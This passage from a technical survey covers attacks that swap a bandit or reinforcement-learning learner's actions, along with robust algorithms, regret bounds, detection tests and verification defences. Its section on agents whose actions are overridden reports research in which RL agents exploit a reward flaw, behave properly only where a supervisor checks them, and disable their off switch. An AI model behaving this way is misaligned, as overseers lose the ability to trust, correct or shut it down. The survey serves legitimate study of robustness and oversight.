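The long opening keeps G from being far too small. With 2A choices of each arm, A swaps can bring the averages of the best and worst arms closer together by at most A·D/(2A), or half of D. The learner still sees a gap of at least half of D, so 2G is at least D, and the last term of the score is at least A·D/N. With high probability, the best arm's score therefore never falls below its true mean, and the learner stops choosing an inferior arm once its two extra terms are too small to make up for its gap.

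Theorem 3 of Liu and Lai turns this into a bound on regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, each inferior arm i adds at most the larger of these two amounts:

- (8σ²K/Δᵢ) · log(π²T²/(3δ)), the cost of noise;
- A · (Δᵢ + 2D + 8√((σ²K/A) · log(4π²A²/(3δ)))), the cost of caution.

The regret is therefore of order max(log T, A). If A is of order log T, the regret stays logarithmic, while a UCB learner facing that many swaps can have regret proportional to T. The paper's constants are slightly too small, because the learner can go on choosing an arm while the sum of the two margins exceeds its gap, but the proof compares each margin with the gap separately. Correcting this at most doubles the regret term from the margin for swaps and quadruples the term from noise.

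### What the protection costs

Liu and Lai tested MOUCB in the experiment where the LCB and oracle attacks steered the UCB learner to the arm with mean 0.6. The attacker could make at most 2,000 swaps, and MOUCB allowed for A = 3,000 swaps. Under both attacks, MOUCB chose the best arm almost as often as UCB did without an attack.

This was an easy test. During the opening, the learner plays the arms in rotation, and the oracle attack swaps eight of every ten choices. If the attacker swaps whenever its rule calls for it, it uses up all 2,000 swaps in the first 2,500 of the 60,000 opening rounds. Only about 250 of each arm's 6,000 rewards are then false. The best arm's average drops from 1.0 to 0.96 and the second-best arm's from 0.9 to 0.87, so the ranking doesn't change. A learner that tried every arm 6,000 times and kept the one with the best average would also have passed.

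A cleverer attacker would spend all 2,000 swaps on the best arm, whose average would then be 0.7 after the opening, level with the fourth-best arm. MOUCB would still recover. The swaps remove 1,800 in reward from the best arm's record, so its average after N pulls is 1 − 1,800/N, but the last term of its score is at least 2,700/N, which more than offsets the loss.

The learner's regret is high even if nobody attacks. In the opening, it chooses each of the nine inferior arms 6,000 times. Their gaps add up to 4.5, so the opening adds 27,000 to the regret. Right after the opening, the term for possible swaps still adds about 0.95 to every score, and the learner keeps trying inferior arms until that term shrinks. With σ = 0.1, it chooses the second-best arm about 60,000 times before dropping it. The total regret is about 52,000, compared with about 40 for UCB by a similar rough estimate.

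Those extra choices take up only 1.7% of ten million rounds, so they are barely visible in Liu and Lai's plots. The resulting loss is also small next to the 4 million that a UCB learner loses when an attacker steers it onto this target. But the learner takes this loss even if no attack comes, and the loss grows in proportion to A.

### When the budget is too low

Theorem 3 guarantees nothing if the attacker makes more than A swaps, although the learner doesn't necessarily fail at once. Suppose the attacker in the simulated setting swaps in the worst arm whenever the learner chooses one of the four arms better than the target. The learner gives up each of those arms after about 6,700 choices, so the attacker needs about 27,000 swaps, which is nine times the budget but less than 0.3% of the rounds.

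From then on, the learner loses 0.4 per round. UCB's bonus for an arm grows with the round number, but MOUCB's margins depend only on how often the learner has chosen the arm, so the learner never returns to an arm that has fallen behind.

### Swaps as corrupted rewards

A larger body of work studies learners that tolerate corrupted rewards, where an adversary may change the rewards by a total of at most C. Swaps are a special case. Each swap changes the mean of a recorded reward by at most D, and any other difference is ordinary noise from the substitute arm, so A swaps use a budget of at most C = A·D.

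The regret bounds usually count the arms the learner chose, so they need an adjustment for swapped rounds, in which the learner also loses the difference between the chosen and the played arm. This adds at most another A·D to the bound.

Bounds for corrupted rewards carry over to swapped actions only if they hold against an adversary that sees the learner's choice before acting, as a swapper always does. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which introduced this line of work, assumes a weaker adversary that knows the probability of each choice but has to fix the corrupted rewards of all arms before the learner draws one.

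Their main algorithm depends on this secrecy. It runs about log T copies of a simple learner that tries arms in rotation and eliminates bad ones. In each round it picks one copy at random, choosing copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). A copy that acts in only one round out of C receives about one unit of corruption on average, so its conclusions are reliable and can override those of the faster copies.

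An attacker that sees the chosen arm can swap every choice of a non-target arm without knowing which copy is acting, so all the copies learn from false data. Without corruption, the algorithm's regret is of order log² T, so by the argument from the learner's own guarantee, order log² T swaps are enough to steer it to the target arm.

The BARBAR algorithm, from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019), has the same weakness. It works in epochs and chooses each arm with a probability based on how good the arm looked in the previous epoch. The paper states that the corruption in a round is independent of the learner's choice in that round. Suppose an arm gets 10,000 of the million rounds in an epoch. An adversary that corrupts 10,000 rounds without knowing the learner's choices hits this arm about 100 times and shifts its average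 by at most about 1% of D, whereas a swapper can hit it all 10,000 times.

Liu and Lai write that the defence of Lykouris and colleagues does not apply to swaps, which is true of the main algorithm but not of the simpler one at the start of the same paper. The simpler algorithm takes C as an input and adds C/N to the usual margin of an arm chosen N times. This protects the learner whether or not the adversary sees the choice, because C bounds the total change to the arm's record in both cases.

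### Known and unknown budgets

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analysed this simpler algorithm against an attacker that sees both the choice and the reward. The learner tries all the remaining arms in rotation and removes an arm when its average trails the best one by more than

2 · (√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N).

If nobody attacks, and ignoring noise, the learner tries an arm with gap Δ about 2C/Δ times before dropping it. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so every inferior arm adds about 2C, whatever its gap. In the ten-arm setting, C = 3,000 × 0.9 = 2,700, and the nine inferior arms add 48,600 in total, close to MOUCB's 52,000. MOUCB has the advantage of estimating D itself. A learner that doesn't know D but knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1 can set C = A.

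With noise, the regret is of order Σ log T/Δᵢ + KC. Wang and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid the term KC, and their argument also applies to swaps. Suppose one of K arms gives a reward of D and the others give zero. The attacker replaces the good arm with another whenever the learner chooses it, until its A swaps run out. The learner sees only zeros until it has chosen the good arm more than A times, and it doesn't know which arm that is. It may have to try about half of the arms A times each, so its regret is of order K·A·D. In the simulated setting, K·A·D is 27,000, so MOUCB's regret is within a small factor of the regret that is unavoidable in the worst case.

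A learner that doesn't know the budget is worse off. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that runs in phases of doubling length. It assumes a large budget at first, when mistakes matter most, and halves the assumed budget in each phase, subject to a cap. It may eliminate the best arm, but only if another arm that is nearly as good remains. Its regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten arms and ten million rounds, the first term is 10,000. The second is 81,000 for 100 swaps (C = 90) and 8.1 million for 1,000 swaps (C = 900), which is close to the maximum possible regret.

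Wang and colleagues' other algorithm runs many copies, each assuming a different budget of swaps (2, 4, 8 and so on), and a second bandit algorithm learns which copy to use. One version has regret of order √(KC) · T^(2/3). For 1,000 swaps this expression is about 4.4 million, which is better but still large.

The square in C² is unavoidable for a learner whose regret without attacks is of order √T. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget of twice the learner's guaranteed regret without attacks can make its regret grow in proportion to T. For this learner, that budget is of order √T, and its square is of order T. A good learner gathers little evidence about the arms it drops, so an attacker can mislead it with few swaps. To withstand A swaps, a learner must be prepared to waste a comparable number of rounds when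 nobody attacks.

Bogunovic and colleagues study linear bandits in which all the arms share one unknown list of d numbers. The attacker sees both the chosen arm and the noise. The learner removes arms in epochs, as in the K-armed case, and plays each arm used in its estimate a minimum number of times, so that no estimate rests on only a few rewards. With a known budget, the regret is of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C, and an unknown budget adds a C² term. Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that regret must be at least of order dC.

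For a known budget, later work closed the remaining gap to this lower bound. He et al. (2022) reached d√T + dC by giving less weight to rewards from arms the learner is uncertain about. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, achieve √(dT log K) + dC even when the hidden list of numbers changes every round. The usual learners for this case use importance weighting, so a false reward from an arm with a probability of 0.01 counts a hundredfold. An attacker that sees the choices can save its budget for such rounds. Di and Gu's algorithm limits the influence of each reward separately from the arm's probability. With infinitely many arms, their method reaches d√T + dC but requires an impractical amount of computation.

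Recent papers confirm that when the budget is unknown, the guarantees a learner can achieve depend heavily on whether the attacker sees its choices. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) concludes that a learner cannot in general keep its known-budget rate if the budget is unknown and the attacker sees the choices. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) obtains d√T + d^(3/2)·C without knowing C, but assumes the adversary acts before the learner chooses. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) and *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) make the same assumption, so their guarantees don't cover swaps.

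The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm from | Problem | Attacker sees the choice | Learner knows the budget | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (main algorithm) | K arms | No | No | K·C·Σ 1/Δᵢ |
| Gupta and colleagues | K arms | No | No | Σ 1/Δᵢ + KC |
| Liu and Lai | K arms | Yes | Yes | max(1, A) for fixed K and gaps |
| Wang and colleagues | K arms | Yes | Yes | Σ 1/Δᵢ + KC |
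| Wang and colleagues | K arms | Yes | No | √(KT) + KC² |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Linear | Yes | Yes | √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Linear | Yes | No | √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C + C² |
| Di and Gu | Linear, changing rewards | Yes | Yes | √(dT log K) + dC |

### Budgets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner needs protection against false transitions as well as false rewards. The budget in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) adds up the changes to the mean rewards and to the next-state probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1, one swapped step can change the mean reward by up to 1 and these probabilities by up to 2 in total, so a budget of 3A covers A swapped steps.

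The paper has two algorithms that differ in what the attacker may see. BARBAR-RL extends BARBAR by treating each policy as an arm, and its guarantee requires the attacker to act before seeing the learner's policy for the episode. BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL allows the attacker to see each action before deciding what to change. Its regret is of order √T + C², ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, and the learner doesn't have to know C.

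Rangi and colleagues used this bound to show that their combined attack on actions and rewards could not succeed with much less manipulation, but they mistakenly credited the bound to BARBAR-RL. Their conclusion still holds because it requires only one learner with this guarantee.

The guarantee holds as long as the number of swaps grows more slowly than √T, but the algorithm is not practical. It has to estimate the value of every policy in a very large set. The ring environment from Liu and Lai's experiments, with ten states, five actions and ten steps, has 5¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁷⁰. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their exploration routine is inefficient.

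Another approach is to train a learner against simulated attackers. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for models that learn a new task from the record of their own interactions. In its bandit tests, where attackers poisoned 40% of the steps, training against a weak attacker also helped against attackers with three and five times that attacker's budget. The paper leaves action poisoning to future work.

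### Policies that expect some actions to fail

Action-robust reinforcement learning also deals with replaced actions, but it has a different aim. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, looked for policies that still do well when an adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action or adds a disturbance to it. Liu, Zhou, Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, studied the version in which the agent's own action goes through with probability 1 − ρ and the worst possible action replaces it with probability ρ. The value of a state is then

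V(s) = (1 − ρ) · maxₐ Q(s, a) + ρ · minₐ Q(s, a),

and they gave an algorithm that learns the best policy for this criterion with close to the smallest possible regret.

Suppose the delivery van could also receive a command on the open road that makes it crash, for a reward of −5. With ρ = 0.1, the open road is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.31, and the traffic jam, where no such command exists, is worth 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. The motorway is now worth 0.3 + 0.31 = 0.61 and the town centre 0.4 + 0.37 = 0.77, so the robust policy chooses the town centre, which leads to the jam.

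In a bandit, the criterion does not change which arm is best, because a replaced choice earns the same reward whatever the agent chose. The criterion also assumes that the agent can learn what each action really does. An action-manipulation attack corrupts that knowledge, and robustness to failed commands does not make a policy safer if the policy was computed from rewards credited to the wrong actions.

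## When the learner can find out which arm was played

MOUCB and the other learners that allow for swaps cannot tell which arm produced a reward. In some systems a learner could find out, for example if a news site logged the headline its page server displayed or a delivery van reported its actual speed. Liu and Lai's attack works only if the learner lacks this information.

### Filing rewards under the played arm

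In the three-arm example, A, B and C have means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B. Suppose the learner sees which arm was played after each round and records the reward under that arm. It then has the same records as the attacker, and its averages converge to the true means. When it chooses A and the attacker plays C, the reward improves its estimate of C and leaves its record of A unchanged.

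A's uncertainty bonus doesn't shrink either, so a UCB learner chooses A again in the next round, and the attacker has to swap again. The 56 swaps that were enough for a million rounds now last for 56 rounds and reduce the learner's total reward by about 34. Then the learner gets A's real rewards and stays with A.

More generally, the learner chooses an inferior arm only if it has too few rewards from that arm or if the attacker swapped an earlier choice of it. The usual bound limits the first kind of choice, and each swap therefore adds at most D, the difference between the best and worst means, to the regret. In the ten-arm setting, 3,000 swaps add at most 2,700, compared with a regret of about 52,000 for MOUCB with a budget of that size. The learner does not need to be given a budget and has no extra regret if nobody attacks.

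An attacker who can swap the arm in every round still does harm. A learner that credits each reward to the arm played keeps choosing A, gets C every time and earns 0.2 per round. If it credited rewards to the arm it chose, it would settle on B and earn 0.5. If the interference never ends, rewards recorded by chosen arm are more useful, so a careful learner would keep both records.

Medical researchers study a version of this problem without an attacker, called noncompliance, in which patients don't take the treatment their doctor recommends. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, describe identical patients who take a treatment with probability p if the doctor prescribes it and 1 − p if not, with p below one half. Suppose p = 0.3, and 80% of patients recover with the treatment and 40% without it. Then 52% recover if the doctor prescribes it and 68% if not. A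 learner that compares recovery rates by prescription finds a difference of 0.16 in favour of not prescribing. One that compares them by treatment taken finds a difference of 0.4 in favour of the treatment, and needs about a sixth as many patients to detect it.

Stirn (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, proves that any noncompliance raises the existing regret bounds for two arms with yes-or-no rewards, and adapts Thompson sampling to both observed and hidden noncompliance. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) argues that the designer should choose the goal before the algorithm, because the best recommendation today may differ from the best treatment once the learner controls treatment directly. Likewise, an attacked news site needs the true mean rewards if it expects to remove the attacker, and otherwise needs the best choice under attack.

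Records of the played arm can also mislead the learner if the attacker knows something about the round that the learner doesn't. For example, the attacker could let headline A through only for readers who rarely click on anything. The rewards recorded for A would then be genuine, but their average would be too low.

### Messages that get lost

A device can also play the wrong arm by accident. *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (Hanna, Karakas and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that sends its choices over an unreliable link, for example to a drone or a medical micro-robot in a vein. The link drops each message with probability ε, and when it does, the device repeats the last arm it received. The learner sees the reward through its own sensors, but not whether the message arrived.

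Repeating the last arm works better than playing a random one. If the device played a random arm after every lost message, with ε = 0.3, the three arms would appear to have means of 0.71, 0.5 and 0.29. The learner would still find A, but the random plays would continue and reduce the total reward by about 90,000 over a million rounds. A device that repeats its last arm keeps playing A once the learner consistently chooses A.

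Until the learner finds out which arm was played, it can credit rewards to the wrong arm. If it sends A and then C, and the second message is lost, A is played again and the learner records the reward under C. Learners built for corrupted rewards don't solve this, because losing a fixed share of messages produces corruption proportional to the number of rounds T, and their regret bounds grow with the corruption.

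To deal with dropped choices, Hanna and colleagues send each choice α times in a row and record only the last reward, where α is 2 log T / log(1/ε), rounded up. The link drops all α copies with probability at most 1/T². For ε = 0.5 and T = 1 million rounds, α is 40. This method works with any bandit algorithm and raises its worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/√(1 − ε).

A second algorithm, Lingering SAE, tries each remaining arm many times in a row, ignores the first half of those rewards and then eliminates the arms that look bad. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret is of order

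√(KT) + K/(1 − ε),

and no algorithm can improve on this order. The second term reflects the 1/(1 − ε) attempts that a message needs on average. If only one arm pays anything, the learner may have to get messages through for a large share of the K arms before it finds that arm.

*Multi-Agent Bandit Learning through Heterogeneous Action Erasure Channels* (Hanna, Karakas and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several devices that lose messages at different rates. In a run of a million rounds, a device that loses 10% of its messages must wait 23 rounds after each change of arm, and one that loses 90% must wait 524. The algorithm therefore also schedules which device tries which arm. In the paper's simulations, ordinary algorithms that ignored the losses could have regret proportional to T.

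In *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2025), the device reports whether each message arrived, so the learner always knows which arm was played. This feedback doesn't change the order of the worst-case regret, because messages are still lost at the same rate. But the learner can stop resending a message once one copy arrives, and it doesn't need to know the loss rate ε. With ε = 0.9 and a million rounds, this takes ten attempts on average, compared with 263 without feedback. In simulations with 50 arms, feedback lowered the regret by a constant factor, and the advantage grew with the loss rate.

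### Why repetition does not stop an attacker

These guarantees assume that losses don't depend on the learner's choices, but an attacker's swaps do. The scheme that sends every choice 40 times uses only the fortieth reward, so the attacker only needs to swap that play. UCB makes 25,000 decisions under this scheme instead of a million. The formula for inferior arms implies that it chooses A at most 41 times, so 41 swaps are enough to steer it to B, compared with 56 without the scheme. The learner also discards the 39 genuine rewards that could have exposed each swap.

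Reports of which arm was played don't solve this either. If an attacker blocked every message for arm A, the learner would keep resending A while the device repeated its last arm. Karakas and colleagues leave open the case where an adversary chooses the losses. The reports must also travel by a route the attacker can't alter, or it could forge them.

*Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) considers a link that changes commands instead of dropping them. In its main example, the device plays the requested arm with probability 1 − ε and the next arm in a fixed circle with probability ε. A learner that knows these probabilities can usually calculate the true means from the average reward for each requested arm, but it can't when the number of arms is even and ε = 1/2. For example, four arms with means 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 produce the same averages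 as four with means 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, although the best arm is the first in one set and the second in the other.

The three-arm attack creates the same difficulty. The rewards recorded for A all come from C, so even a learner that knew the attacker's rule could not work out A's mean from them.

Coded commands can help when the attacker can change each command into only some of the others. Suppose six arms are arranged in a circle and the attacker can change a command only to the next arm. The learner can then request only even-numbered arms in even rounds and odd-numbered arms in odd rounds, so a device that receives "3" in an even round can decode it as 2. This at most doubles the number of rounds, whatever ε is. The coding fails if the attacker can turn any command into any other.

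### Learning under a supervisor who overrides actions

In reinforcement learning, someone may replace an agent's action to protect it, for example to keep a car on the road. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines what agents learn in this case. It uses a modified-action Markov decision process, in which a fixed rule determines the played action from the state and the agent's policy. The agent observes the played action and updates that action's Q-value.

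Suppose a supervisor of the delivery van replaces "fast" on the open road with "slow" 19 times out of 20. Four kinds of learner respond differently:

- Q-learning values the next state by its best action. It continues to value the open road at 0.9, so it takes the motorway and asks for "fast".
- Virtual Sarsa values the next state by the action its policy would choose there, and ends up with the same policy.
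- Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually played there. It values the open road at about 0.24 and takes the town centre, where nobody overrides it. On the open road, it would still ask for "fast".
- Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward. They find the motorway at medium speed.

A Q-learner that credits the chosen action also finds the motorway at medium speed, because its record for "fast" contains mostly the rewards of "slow". These are the results:

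| Learner | Road | Request on the open road | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, played action | Motorway | Fast | 0.54 |
| Empirical Sarsa, played action | Town centre | Fast | 0.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Motorway | Medium | 0.9 |
| Q-learning, chosen action | Motorway | Medium | 0.9 |

A learner that credits the action it chose treats whoever changes its actions, whether a supervisor or an attacker, as part of the environment and adapts to them. If Q-learning instead updates on the action that was played, Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges to the true Q-values however its actions are changed, as long as every action keeps being played in every state. The LCB-H attack breaks this condition by replacing every non-target choice with the target or the suspected worst action, so the good actions are rarely played.

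In their main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts the task, for a reward of −3, if the policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. Ten percent of the time, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose.

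Langlois and Everitt trained each learner for ten million steps, and each reached the same policy in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, earning an expected reward of −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploited the flaw there, earning 0.6. Evolution strategies behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, earning 2.7. An honest agent would have earned 1.8. They consider the behaviour of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite the low rewards, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

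In two other environments, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later actions partly random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Q-learning would also learn to avoid the whisky if it updated the value of the action it chose instead of the one played. This works only if the override depends on just the state and the chosen action. In the simulation experiment, the override also depends on the rest of the policy.

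### Testing whether an arm's rewards have changed

A learner that can't observe the played arm may still notice that an arm's rewards have changed. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test for this. After every reward, the learner computes an interval around the arm's average, using the same margin CB(N) as the LCB attacker. If the arm's mean is constant, all of its intervals should contain that mean, so the test raises an alarm when they no longer share a point. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

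The test often exposes reward poisoning because the attacker has to push an arm's average far below its first rewards. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the attack of Jun and colleagues with high probability. Wang and colleagues designed a stealthy attack that lowers every reward from most arms by a constant amount, starting with the first. It can't do this to the arm the learner tries first, so it lowers that arm's average only as far as the test allows. The attack works if that arm's first reward is less than CB(1) above the target's mean. Otherwise, they prove that no attack on UCB is likely to succeed undetected while keeping the total change to the rewards small.

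Wang and colleagues tested only reward poisoning, so what follows about swaps is an inference from their test and the three-arm example. The LCB attacker lets each arm through once at the start, so A's record begins with a genuine reward of about 0.8. The later rewards come from C. If every reward equals its mean, the intervals for A are:

| Rewards filed under A | Average | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
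| 1 | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.475 to 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.177 to 0.623 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.184 | 0.136 to 0.504 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.128 to 0.472 |

The sixth interval lies just below the first, so the alarm comes after five swaps, near round 55 of a million. With noisy rewards, the attacker sometimes mistakes B for the worst arm early on. A's record then contains a few rewards around 0.5, so its average falls more slowly. Two such mistakes would delay the alarm to the tenth reward.

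A careful attacker could swap only some of A's plays and keep the average just inside the permitted range, but B's apparent lead would then be much smaller. By a rough count, the learner would choose A about 440 times, and the attacker would have to swap about 260 of those, compared with 14 without the test.

The test can miss an attacker who starts early. A white-box attacker can swap A's very first play, so that all of A's rewards come from C and there is no change to detect. When rewards are clicks and σ = 0.5, the margin after one reward is about 1.6, so a single genuine click is consistent with any click rate. The test works better against an attacker who starts late. If A already had 900 genuine rewards, the test would raise an alarm after about 410 swaps, while the attacker would need about 900 to pull A's average down to B's. On a real news site, however, the test would also raise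 false alarms whenever a headline went stale.

### Verifying a limited number of rounds

Rangi and colleagues let the learner verify rewards through a secure channel or an audit, with the aim of verifying as few as possible. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while it explores. Once the probability of having picked the wrong arm is at most 1/T, it commits to its choice and ignores all later rewards. It verifies on the order of Σ log T / Δᵢ² rounds, or about 190 in the three-arm example before constants. Its regret stays of order Σ log T / Δᵢ, however much the attacker changes the rewards. Rangi and colleagues also prove that any learner needs at least order log T verifications to keep its regret logarithmic.

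The learner must ignore the later, unverified rewards. If a UCB learner verified only its first 60 choices of each arm and kept learning from unverified rewards, an attacker could wait until the verified choices of A were over. By the rough count, about 110 swaps would then be enough to make the learner drop A.

If the learner can verify only B of T rounds and the attacker's budget is unlimited, the worst-case regret with K arms is at least of order T√(K/B). With B verified rewards, the learner can't reliably distinguish arms whose means differ by less than about √(K/B), so it may spend the remaining rounds on the wrong one. For three arms, a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, T√(K/B) is about 17,000. Another algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, handles an attacker who has a limited budget C and must act before seeing the learner's choice. It keeps the regret to about the smaller of C and T/√B,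 ignoring the number of arms and logarithmic factors.

All of this concerns reward poisoning, in which the chosen arm is played. To carry Secure-ETC over to swaps, the learner would have to protect its commands in the verified rounds, so that the chosen arm gets played. A trustworthy report of the played arm would not be enough, because the attacker could replace A every time the learner chose it, and the exploration would never finish. With protected commands, the learner finds A as before. After it commits to A, false rewards can't hurt it, but it still loses 0.6 every time the attacker plays C instead.
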